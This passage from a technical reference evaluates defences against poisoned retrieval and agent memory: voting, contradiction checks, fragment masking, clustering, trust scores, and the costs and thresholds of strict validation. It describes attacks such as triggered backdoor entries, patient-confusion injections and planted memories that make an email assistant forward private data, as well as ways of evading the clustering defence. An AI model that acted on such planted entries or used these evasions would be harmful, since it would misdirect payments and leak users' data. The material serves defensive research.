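A builder can work out in advance how many poisoned passages such a vote survives. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the right answer without an attack, and n₂ the number for the most popular wrong one. If the attacker inserts k′ passages, they push k′ others out of the results. In the worst case, all of those had supported the right answer, and all the new ones support the same wrong answer. The right answer still wins if

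n₁ − k′ > n₂ + k′, or n₁ − n₂ > 2k′

A clean vote of 5 to 0 survives two poisoned passages. A clean vote of 4 to 0 survives only one, as does a vote of 4 to 1 in which one honest passage is out of date.

### What the formal guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for their two methods of combining text. They report certifiable robust accuracy, the share of test questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the malicious passages contain and wherever they rank. The attacker may know everything about the system, including the defence, but can control only a limited number of the retrieved passages. Most experiments allow one malicious passage in ten.

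On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Standard RAG answered 69% correctly and had no certified accuracy. Against two actual attacks, PoisonedRAG and prompt injection, RobustRAG reduced attack success from over 90% to about 10%. The certified figure is more pessimistic than these results because it must hold under the worst possible attack, and these two attacks were weaker than that.

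The guarantee applies only to malicious passages among those retrieved, so a builder can't use it to determine how many planted entries the store can safely hold. Computing it also requires the correct answer, so a builder can certify results on a test set but not for a live request.

### When every retrieved entry is poisoned

Xiang and colleagues point out that no method can recover the right answer from the passages unless the useful benign ones outnumber the malicious ones. They consider this condition realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results.

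In AgentPoison, by contrast, every retrieval counted in the 81.2% success rate returned only planted entries, so a vote among them would be unanimous for the attacker. That vote would look more convincing than the legitimate 3 to 2 result in the table, so agreement among entries is a poor measure of confidence.

Retrieving more entries may not help much, because the next-nearest honest entries may not contain the relevant information. In the invoice example at the start of this reference, the store has five entries, two of them planted. Of the three honest entries, only the earlier payment gives the real account; the approval procedure and the office hours don't mention one. If the agent retrieves all five entries and both planted ones give the attacker's account, that account wins by 2 to 1.

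The agent can search again with a reworded request, which may no longer contain the trigger. The planted entries could still win a vote over the combined results, but the two searches would support conflicting accounts, and the agent could stop and ask the user.

### Keeping the largest consistent group

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, replace the vote with a test for contradictions. Three of them also worked on RobustRAG, which gives weight to their criticism of it. They write that it performs poorly on ordinary questions and struggles with long answers, because counting keywords or combining probabilities discards much of what the passages contain. Their method selects whole documents and gives those to the model:

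1. The language model answers the question from each document alone.
2. A smaller model, trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one statement supports or contradicts another), compares every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the program links the two documents.
3. The program finds the largest set of documents with no links between them. If several sets tie for largest, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.
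4. The language model answers again, using only the documents in that set.

In an example with five documents, documents 1, 2 and 3 form a consistent set, and so do 1, 2 and 5. The program keeps the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5.

With ten documents, the method needs eleven calls to the language model, 45 comparisons and a search through 1,024 possible sets. The search takes milliseconds, so the model calls take up most of the time. The number of sets doubles with each extra document, and Shen and colleagues switch to sampling smaller groups when there are many more than 20 documents.

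The tie-breaking rule could favour an attacker in an agent's memory. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as evidence of reliability because search engine developers have spent decades countering manipulation. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can influence it, a view that fits agent memory better, since planted entries often rank highest. The tie-breaking rule can also use other measures of reliability, so a builder could break ties by origin label.

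### How accurate the contradiction test must be

If the inference model never makes a mistake, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half of the documents are malicious. Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect model. It allows at most a fifth of the k documents to be malicious and limits two error rates. With m honest documents, these limits are

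ε₁ < μ / m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here ε₁ is the chance that the model reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ is the chance that it misses one between an honest and a malicious answer. The constant μ lies between 0 and ½, δ lies between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. Under these conditions, the chance of selecting any malicious document shrinks exponentially with k once k is large enough.

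With ten documents, two of them malicious, and with μ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the proof requires the model to wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 5% of honest pairs and to miss fewer than about 16% of real contradictions. With 20 documents, four of them malicious, the first limit falls to 2.5%. The proof therefore requires a more accurate model as the number of documents rises.

The chosen inference model scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. The scores cover three possible labels, so they don't translate directly into ε₁ and ε₂, and they don't establish that the model meets the limits. Web pages and company documents may also be harder to compare than test sentences.

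The method also assumes that a malicious document leads to an answer that contradicts those from benign documents. Shen and colleagues argue that it must, because the attacker wants a different output. This argument is convincing for a question with one right answer, but less so for an agent's actions. For example, a planted case might show the agent paying an invoice and also forwarding a copy to an outside address, which need not contradict cases in which it only pays.

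### Splitting documents and masking words

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both call the language model many times per request. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical for most systems. They also object that RobustRAG needs each passage to answer the question on its own, which fails if one document gives a spending limit and another gives the exception to it. Their two defences use only the retriever's encoder, which is usually much smaller than the language model.

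Both target documents that match a request only because an attacker has added text to them. A seller might add such text to make a product appear in unrelated searches. The match then depends on a small part of the document, while an ordinary match usually depends on most of it.

RAGPart relies on the fact that many encoders give a fragment of a document an embedding similar to that of the whole. In the main experiments, it splits each document into five fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the embeddings of every group of three. This gives ten versions of each document, which form ten collections with one version of every document in each. The retriever searches each collection, and RAGPart keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

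Suppose the added text gives one fragment of a planted document a similarity of 0.9 to the request, while the other four have 0.1. Any average of three fragments that includes the altered one has a similarity of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37, and the other averages have 0.1. A relevant document whose fragments all have a similarity of 0.6 ranks above the planted one in all ten searches.

Pathmanathan and colleagues analyse how much altered text this method can tolerate, assuming that a group is harmful only if it contains at least two altered fragments. If the attacker alters two of the five fragments, only three of the ten groups are harmful, so the harmless groups outnumber them and the guarantee holds. If the attacker alters three, seven groups are harmful and the guarantee fails.

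RAGMask leaves the stored documents alone and checks them after retrieval:

1. The retriever returns more documents than the system needs.
2. A program hides one short stretch of a document at a time, for example ten tokens, and measures the document's similarity to the request again.
3. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by δ or more, the program removes that stretch.
4. The program ranks the edited documents again and keeps the best.

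For 20 documents of 200 tokens each, this takes 400 runs of the encoder per request. GMTP, a related method from Tran and colleagues, masks only the tokens that contribute most to the similarity, then uses a language model that predicts missing words to check whether those tokens belong there.

### Results by attack and retriever

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested four attacks designed to make unrelated documents match a question. Two use HotFlip to add tokens chosen to raise the similarity, one placing them together and the other spreading them through the document. A third copies the question into the document. The fourth, their own AdvRAGgen, uses a trained language model to reword the document so that it matches.

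The table gives results on Natural Questions. Each attack cell shows the share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted document, first with no defence, then with RAGPart and then with RAGMask. These figures measure only retrieval, not how often the language model would have followed the planted text. The last column shows how often the retriever found at least one useful document when there was no attack.

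| Retriever | HotFlip | HotFlip, spread out | Copied question | AdvRAGgen | Useful document found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 87 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 4 / 9% | 78 / 3 / 4% | 91 / 6 / 8% | 78 / 54 / 69% |
| ANCE | 61 / 1 / 4% | 45 / 0 / 6% | 68 / 0 / 8% | 79 / 3 / 8% | 55 / 18 / 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 18 / 0 / 1% | 15 / 8 / 3% | 73 / 0 / 9% | 81 / 7 / 4% | 94 / 76 / 80% |
| GTE Large | 10 / 0 / 1% | 16 / 1 / 4% | 63 / 2 / 4% | 70 / 5 / 7% | 69 / 49 / 59% |

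Both defences stopped most attacks on every retriever. The HotFlip figures for the last two retrievers are low because the attacker's search was short. When Pathmanathan and colleagues ran the search for longer against Multilingual E5, the attack's success rate rose from 16% to 90% without a defence but stayed at or below 6% with either defence. A perplexity filter would probably have missed the copied questions and AdvRAGgen, because those documents had lower perplexity (119 and 74) than clean ones (143).

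The last column undermines the claim that both methods preserve utility. RAGPart lowered the search success rate by 18 to 37 percentage points, and with ANCE the system lost two-thirds of its successful searches. RAGMask lowered the rate by 9 to 20 points. Its figures under attack come from tests that hid ten tokens at a time, but the published results label its figures without an attack as hiding only one, so a builder can't be sure that a single setting would produce both sets of figures.

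A more tolerant RAGMask keeps more useful documents but lets in more attacks. On a set of financial questions without RAGMask, the retriever found a useful document 74% of the time, and the AdvRAGgen attack succeeded 95% of the time. With RAGMask at δ = 0.01, these figures fell to 66% and 7%. At δ = 0.05, they were 73% and 28%.

RAGPart may not need its voting step. In a test on the same financial questions, averaging all five fragments found a useful document 60% of the time, the same as voting over groups of three. The AdvRAGgen attack succeeded 7% of the time with the average and 14% with the vote. The average also needs one search index instead of ten, so it is the better version to try first.

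Neither method can stop a document that is genuinely relevant to the question but answers it falsely. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a page that places Mount Everest in Spain. The false memories in Karunanidhi's tests are similar, since each directly answers a question. RAGPart is also poorly suited to short memories, because a fifth of one sentence may mean very little.

Hiding parts of an entry is more promising against triggered entries. An AgentPoison entry matches a triggered request largely because both contain the trigger, so hiding the trigger in the entry should lower the similarity. However, hiding a customer's name in an honest invoice record would also lower its similarity to a request naming that customer, and the published tests include no triggered attack. AdvRAGgen was also trained only to fool the retriever, so the results don't show what an attacker who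 knew about either defence could do. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need a fragment with an unusually large embedding to defeat averaging, and that a separate check could detect it.

### GuardRAG and suspicious agreement

ReliabilityRAG treats agreement between documents as a good sign, while GuardRAG, the cluster check described earlier, treats it as a warning. Jiao and colleagues compared these two and RobustRAG using the same ten retrieved documents and the version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker has no access to the retriever. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the output, averaged over the three question sets in their published results.

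| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 of 10 poisoned | GPT-4o, 5 of 10 poisoned | Llama-2-13B, 3 of 10 poisoned | Llama-2-13B, 5 of 10 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 31.0% | 71.3% | 81.3% |
| RobustRAG | 27.0% | 33.3% | 27.7% | 70.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16.7% | 41.0% | 14.7% | 40.0% |
| GuardRAG | 6.0% | 3.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

GuardRAG did best throughout, but the test conditions favour it. Three poisoned documents in ten is already more than the one-fifth limit in ReliabilityRAG's theorem and the single poisoned passage that Xiang and colleagues mostly studied. With five in ten, clean documents can't form a majority. The comparison doesn't show how the defences rank against a single planted document, which GuardRAG can't remove.

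ReliabilityRAG did worse than no defence when tested with GPT-4o and five poisoned documents, probably because the planted documents formed the largest consistent set and the method discarded clean documents that would have helped the model. Any filter that keeps the majority carries this risk. InstructRAG, a defence that has the model explain how the documents support its answer, did even worse, with an average attack success rate of 84.0% in the same test.

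Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to break up the cluster. Splitting five planted passages into groups of three and two achieved little, since the attack succeeded 6% of the time with GuardRAG and 76% without it. A stronger attacker generated 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the defence to choose five that were less alike. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence. Against this attacker, the system answered 64% of questions correctly.

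GuardRAG also needs spare clean documents to replace the documents it removes. In a test with Llama-2-13B and three planted passages, checking five retrieved documents reduced attack success from 76% to 8%, but the system answered only 60% of questions correctly. With ten documents, attack success was 3% and accuracy was 86%.

### When honest documents agree

Without an attack, GuardRAG removed 11.4% of the honest documents and the system answered 90% of questions correctly. Jiao and colleagues give no accuracy for the undefended system in this test, so any loss of accuracy from the filtering is unknown. When they added honest documents that stated the same facts in different words, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest documents and accuracy was 72%.

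These accuracy figures may also be too high for questions about private information. In one case, the model was asked which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. The check grouped five planted passages with four genuine ones and removed all nine, leaving only an irrelevant page of apartment listings. The model still gave the right county, presumably because it knew the answer from training, but it would not have known a company's hotel limit that way.

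Jiao and colleagues cite AgentPoison but did not test GuardRAG on any triggered attack. If all the retrieved entries were planted and formed one tight cluster of at least three, the check would in principle remove them all. The agent would then have to act without examples or ask for help, which is safer than following a unanimous vote for the attacker's chosen action.

GuardRAG makes no extra calls to the language model. In Jiao and colleagues' measurements, it took 7.7 seconds and 408 tokens per question, compared with 12.0 seconds and 1,476 tokens for RobustRAG and 11.3 seconds and 1,979 tokens for ReliabilityRAG. Even 7.7 seconds is a long wait for an agent that retrieves memories at every step.

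### Comparing reasoning paths in agent memory

Memories of past tasks allow a different comparison, because each suggests a way to handle the current request. A-MemGuard, a defence for agent memory, compares the reasoning paths that follow from several related memories and looks for one that differs from the consensus.

For example, an invoice agent might retrieve four records of earlier payments. Three lead it to match the invoice to an order, look up the supplier's account in the register and pay. The fourth leads it to match the invoice and then pay an account given in the email. Each of its steps may look reasonable alone, but comparing it with the others shows that the look-up is missing. A legitimate record of an unusual case, such as a payment made by hand while the register was offline, would also stand out.

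*When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that this approach can't work for fact-based memory, because facts have no reasoning paths to compare. This objection comes from a review of earlier defences, not from an experiment. It is persuasive for most facts. If an agent has only one memory of a colleague's email address, there is nothing to compare that memory with. Several memories of the same fact would allow a simple vote on its value, but an agent that merges or overwrites old facts often keeps only the newest.

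This gap affects many systems. Of the five memory designs the same paper tests, only ExpeL stores action plans. For all five, the paper proposes a screen in which a language model examines each retrieved memory alongside the current request. Besides applying the contradiction check mentioned earlier, the screen drops memories that are irrelevant or that contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. It can therefore reject a lone false memory, but its decisions depend on the model's judgement and on accurate source records.

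Checking for consensus among reasoning paths has the same weakness as checking for it among passages. If the retriever returns only planted records, their paths will agree. The MINJA attack can fill a shared memory with such records, and a legitimate record could then look like the anomaly.

### What each method tolerates and costs

The tests of the document checks described here used no triggers, so their results don't show how well the checks stop a backdoor. The figures below also don't allow a ranking of the checks, because they come from different models, questions and definitions of success.

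| Method | Poisoned entries tolerated | Extra model calls per request | Loss on clean questions | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Fewer than the useful honest passages; mostly tested with 1 in 10 | One language-model call per group, and a final call in the keyword version | None on RealtimeQA (71%, against 69% without it) | Covered by the proof, within its limit |
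| ReliabilityRAG | Up to a fifth in the main theorem; under half with a perfect contradiction test | One language-model call per document, plus a comparison of every pair | Shen and colleagues report high accuracy | Covered by the theorem if the error limits hold |
| RAGPart | Two altered fragments in five, under a simplifying assumption | No language-model calls; ten searches instead of one | 18–37 points fewer useful searches on Natural Questions | Not tested |
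| RAGMask | No stated limit | No language-model calls; one encoder run per hidden stretch | 9–20 points fewer useful searches on Natural Questions | Not tested |
| GuardRAG | Tested with up to 5 in 10; can't remove groups of one or two | No language-model calls; embeds and groups the results | Unknown; 90% accuracy with the defence | Tested; 23% attack success |

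## What strict validation costs and how to set thresholds

Attackers plant few entries, but a check runs on all of them, so most of its drawbacks come from checking harmless text. A check may withhold a true memory and make the agent's answer worse. If it calls a language model, it uses extra tokens and adds delay. Someone has to review what it flags, and users who are often asked for approval may start approving without reading.

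Strict validation can greatly reduce how many legitimate tasks an agent completes. *The Price of Safety* cites a test on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Four defences on harmless conversations

In the same paper, Pritom Bhowmik measures the side effects of four simple defences when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five long dialogues from LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory, with 255 questions whose evidence lay within those turns, and ran each defence three times. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as both agent and checker.

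Two of the defences use fixed rules. One compares each turn with eight text patterns typical of injections, and the other blocks any turn that did not come from the user. The write-time check uses the model to classify each turn as suspicious or not. The read-time filter retrieves ten memories per question and uses the model to label each one as trust or drop.

| Defence | Items withheld | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
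|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance rule | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Write-time model check | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Read-time filter | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four together | 9 turns, and 1.3% of memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy. But the 95% intervals are ±2.4 to ±4.6 points wide, so a loss of one or two points could easily have gone undetected.

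Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gains as a benefit, which seems right. The write-time check blocked the same three turns in every run, and each block changed the memories that the system extracted from later turns. Stores also vary when nothing is blocked. Accuracy on one dialogue was 9 points higher with the provenance rule than without it, even though the rule never blocked anything.

The read-time filter dropped only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory, because each question draws on ten. The filter also checks a memory again every time the agent retrieves it, so its mistakes recur. Memories that it dropped at least once were dropped 2.4 times on average.

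An outside annotator examined 50 of these drops without seeing the agent's answers. Only two had any justification in the memory's content, and both were among four doubtful cases that Bhowmik decided personally. Another 26 drops removed a memory relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore have missed most of the withheld evidence. Bhowmik suggests, but did not test, showing the filter the question and the original turn, which would use more tokens.

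### Why two of the zeros mean little

LoCoMo does not record the source of each turn, and the test treated every turn as the user's own. The provenance rule therefore had nothing to block, so its result of zero does not show how it would affect an agent that reads email, where it would block every message.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on an email assistant, which stored only what the user typed. In one test, the assistant's success rate at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%.

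The zero false positives for text patterns are slightly more informative. Fixed patterns give the same result on every run, so the evidence is 0 of 750 different turns. The true false positive rate on similar chat could still be about 0.4% (3 divided by 750), as high as the write-time model check's rate. It could be much higher on an IT helpdesk, where staff discuss and quote injection attacks.

### An alarm budget

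Even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones, because attacks are rare. If p is the share of writes that are injections, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p r / (p r + (1 − p) f)

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 writes, of which 100 are injections. Karunanidhi's full screening pipeline caught 83.2% of indirect injections. It also flagged 0.1% of ordinary harmless text and 3.5% of harmless sentences containing words that detectors react to. The middle row below assumes that 5% of writes contain such words, and the last column allows two minutes per alarm.

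| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83 | 100 | 45% | 6 hours |
| 0.27% | 83 | 270 | 24% | 12 hours |
| 3.5% | 83 | 3,497 | 2.3% | 119 hours |

The screen misses 17 injections in every row. If only ten of the 100,000 writes were injections, the share of alarms that are real in the top row would fall from 45% to about 8%.

The recall of 0.832 does not apply to plain false statements, since the same pipeline refused none of the 360 that Karunanidhi planted. If the attacker's 100 entries were of that kind, the pipeline would raise the same false alarms and probably catch none of the entries. A short review queue is therefore not evidence that the store is clean.

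A builder can also calculate how many false alarms come with each extra catch. Without its model stage, the pipeline had a recall of 0.62 and flagged 1.5% of the sentences with trigger words. Adding the stage catches 21 more of the 100 injections but raises about 2,000 more false alarms on text of that kind, or 94 for each extra catch. Reviewing those 94 takes about three hours, which may be worthwhile if the injection could cause a payment but not if it could only change a lunch suggestion. On ordinary text, the false positive rate was 0.1% with or without the stage, so the extra catches require only the added model calls.

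### When normal use triggers the alarm

Some checks have a high false positive rate because they flag something the agent is supposed to do. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that examines the sequence of an agent's operations for signs of data theft. The agents' harmless task was to recall some facts from memory and email a status report to the team.

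Across 4,160 sessions with 13 models, the detector flagged 24.7% when recalling a memory was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. It flagged every session where the agent recalled a memory before sending. The detector's earlier published false positive rate came from sessions where a defence had stopped an attack, so it did not reflect ordinary work.

Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because one recalled memory triggered the detector as strongly as five. A theft and a status report differ in the recipient's address, which the detector is designed to ignore, so including the address would help more than changing the threshold.

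### The health-record study

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues found a similar problem with a trust score. They first tested how existing memories affect MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user makes the agent confuse two patients. They added six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. The table shows how often the agent then used the wrong patient's data.

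| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, 3 records retrieved | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records, 3 retrieved | about 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records, 5 retrieved | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records, 10 retrieved | 38% | 27% |

The legitimate records competed with the planted ones for places in the results and showed the model the correct pattern. An overly strict check could therefore make the agent less safe, because each legitimate record it discards leaves more room for any planted record that passes.

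The attack may not be much harder in a real hospital system with millions of records, though Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect it to be. Only records that resemble the question compete to be retrieved, so a patient with two records may be no better protected in a huge store than in a small one. The experiment also used a single question about one pair of patients.

They then built a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1:

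1. A guard model rates whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether its answer matches the correct one.
2. A program adjusts the score by checking the answer against the dataset again, and can also rerun the code in an isolated environment.
3. The program looks for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another.
4. The agent saves the memory only if the final score is high enough and no critical check has failed.

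The first two steps use the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital agent would not have. The published results may therefore overstate how well the score would work in practice.

The defence ran against 101 attack queries under two models, with the same settings for both. With GPT-4o-mini, it considered 23 candidate memories and rejected all of them. The logs link only two of the 23 to attack queries, so most of the rejected entries were probably legitimate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted entry, including the poisoned ones, had a perfect trust score of 1.0.

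The paper concludes that builders must calibrate the threshold carefully, but its scores suggest that calibration would not have been enough. In both runs, all the rejected entries scored 0.4 or less and all the accepted ones scored 1.0, so any threshold between those values would have produced the same decisions. A lower threshold could have accepted some of the 23 entries rejected in the GPT-4o-mini run, but no threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned entries in the Gemini run from the 28 legitimate ones. Before choosing a threshold, a builder should plot the scores of known legitimate and poisoned entries. If the two groups overlap as much as they did in the Gemini run, the builder has to change how entries are scored.

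### Three saving policies for an office assistant

Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested a defence with several levels of strictness in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Their attack, GhostWriter, sends misleading emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant. Without the defence, the assistant stored about 98% of the planted content across five memory systems and four language models, and the attack later changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time.

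Under the most lenient policy, a model decides whether a new entry is likely to be useful. The middle policy has the model score four properties from 0 to 1, and a program then calculates

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact information. The origin score is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

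An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a vulnerability of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the policy rejects it. But a claim in an untrusted email that a colleague has a new address scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, so the agent saves it. Contact information always passes the vulnerability test, whoever sends it, even though a false change of address is one of the paper's examples of the attack.

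The strictest policy uses seven criteria and rejects an entry outright if it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. A second model call checks for signs that the attacker manipulated the first. Torres and colleagues tested the policies on politely worded attacks, which were the hardest to detect.

| Policy | Planted entries saved |
|---|---|
| Lenient | About 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
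| Middle | 70–84% with Gemini, as low as 71% with GPT-5.4-mini, little change with DeepSeek |
| Strict | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |

When the strict policy was combined with a screen on retrieved memories, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time with the three larger models and about 20% of the time with Llama.

The measured loss in performance was small. With the A-Mem memory system, the strict policy or the retrieval screen lowered agreement with reference answers by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. ExpeL, which stores action plans, seemed to lose more performance as the policies became stricter. With Llama, even the lenient policy blocked many legitimate memories.

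Torres and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable, and for their test it is. But the test simulated a week with only 32 events, so a policy that wrongly rejected 3% of honest entries would have affected about one event. They also chose the formulas' weights by intuition and did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

The strict policy let in 15% of planted entries with three models and 77% with another, so replacing the model that applies the policy can matter more than changing the policy's threshold. Builders should repeat the tests after every model update.

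### Averages that hide a broken task

The strictest rule would have an agent ignore its memory. Ouyang and Hou included such a rule in their simulation, and it stopped every attack and every legitimate action. Less drastic rules can also block all legitimate actions in one kind of task while the average across tasks still looks acceptable.

Das and colleagues therefore measured seven kinds of task separately. Their attack plants a memory that makes an email assistant forward private information when the user later mentions a subject such as tax. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a RAG memory.

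| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only what the user typed | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Store nothing from sessions that read the inbox | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% | 71% | 0% |

The harmonic mean of n success rates is n / (1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ), which is zero if any rate is zero. An agent that always succeeds at six kinds of task and always fails at the seventh has an average of 86% and a harmonic mean of 0%. The two defences with a zero in the last column therefore completely broke at least one kind of task. With sending blocked, for example, the assistant can't read an email and then reply to it unless the user intervenes.

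Neither mean reflects how people use a particular assistant. A builder can instead weight each task's success rate by its share of the real workload. A defence that breaks only email replies blocks 5% of the work if replies are 5% of the tasks, and 60% if they are 60%. In Das and colleagues' analysis, the best defence for users who mostly recalled facts was to store nothing from sessions that read the inbox. For users who mostly handled email, it was to store only what the user typed.

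### Users who approve without reading

Asking the user avoids some of these losses, but it depends on the user paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93%. One of its participants described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

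Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic also published the figure to support its automatic alternative. Reports of damage are better evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

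Experience may change how people supervise an agent, not just make them careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

A company could measure attention directly by including fraudulent test payments among approval requests, telling staff that some requests are tests, and recording how many of the tests they refuse. If staff approve half of the test payments, the approval step stops only about half of the attacks that reach it.

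### Setting strictness by harm

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups permissions by consequence, such as spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. The same grouping suits validation, because the harm from a poisoned entry depends on what the agent does with it.

Let p be the probability that an entry is malicious, L the loss if the agent acts on a malicious entry, and C the cost of holding back an honest one. Holding the entry back is worthwhile if

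p L > (1 − p) C, or p > C / (C + L)

For a payment of £4,200 that takes £5 of staff time to confirm, the threshold is 5 / 4,205, or about 0.12%. For a restaurant suggestion, where a malicious memory could cost £20 and leaving out a good one costs £1, it is 1 / 21, or about 4.8%. An entry with a 1% chance of being malicious is therefore acceptable for the suggestion but not for the payment.

A check's score is rarely a true probability, as Gemini's perfect scores for poisoned records show. A builder has to estimate p by labelling a sample of entries in each range of scores. Even then, an attacker can write text that scores well, so a score should not be the only safeguard for serious actions. One possible set of rules is:

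| Use of the entry | When the agent saves it | Before the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Save it with its origin label | Show the source |
| An action that is easy to undo | Quarantine clear matches | Log the action and offer to undo it |
| Sending private information | Quarantine doubtful entries | Require a trusted source or the user's approval |
| Spending or deleting | Quarantine doubtful entries | Require approval tied to the exact action |

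The strictest rules should not apply to every use. Karunanidhi's agent lost nearly all its accuracy when its ranking excluded the untrusted text that held the answers.

### Quarantining instead of deleting

Quarantine lets a builder correct a false alarm, which matters when a check can be wrong as often as Bhowmik's read-time filter. The system should keep the original text, its source and the reason for the alarm, but exclude the entry from retrieval. After a reviewer releases an entry, the system should extract memories from the original text again, because the block may also have changed what the system saved from later turns. The agent can also tell the user that it has withheld something relevant, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

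Quarantining entries that nobody reviews has the same effect as deleting them. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer with two hours a week can handle about 60, so a builder who expects 180 a week needs more reviewers, a better check or a looser threshold for low-risk entries. An attacker could also flood the queue with suspicious text to hide one important entry. Limiting alarms per sender and reviewing entries about payments first would reduce that risk.

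The system also needs a rule for checks that fail to run, and quarantine is a safer default than a pass. In an earlier version of Bhowmik's code, a model call that kept failing counted as a pass, so an outage could have silently turned the defence off.

### Measuring on real traffic

A builder can first run a check for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and log what it would have withheld. A reviewer can then label a random sample without seeing how the agent answered. Rare but important requests, such as a supplier's real change of bank account, need their own sample.

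To measure the effect on answers, the builder should run the same questions with and without the check, using the same model both times. Bhowmik's earlier version used different models and reported that the read-time filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

The number of questions determines how small a loss the test can detect. If the check changes the outcome on a share d of n questions, the 95% interval for the loss extends roughly 1.96 √(d / n) either way. Bhowmik's read-time filter changed the outcome on 10 of 200 answerable questions, which gives 3.1 points, close to the published 3.2. At that share, narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 480 questions, and narrowing it to 1 point takes about 1,900.

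Alongside the attack success rate, the builder should report success on each kind of task, the share of requests that lost an entry, the extra tokens and delay, and the hours of review, all from the same configuration. Karunanidhi argues that the attack success rate can't distinguish a memory that resisted an attack from one that the attack made useless. It also can't show whether a defence has itself made the memory useless. The health-record agent running on GPT-4o-mini stored no entries at all, poisoned or legitimate.

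## Auditing a store, tracing poisoned entries and removing them

Checks on new text do not catch entries that are already in the store. Many agents filled their memories before anyone added checks, and some planted entries get past them. Builders therefore need a way to audit an old store and to trace a strange action back to the entries that caused it.

### The audit in order

| Step | What the auditor does | Basis |
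|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Copies the store, search index, logs and model versions, and holds new writes elsewhere | Engineering judgement |
| List | Finds every entry without a known source | Engineering judgement |
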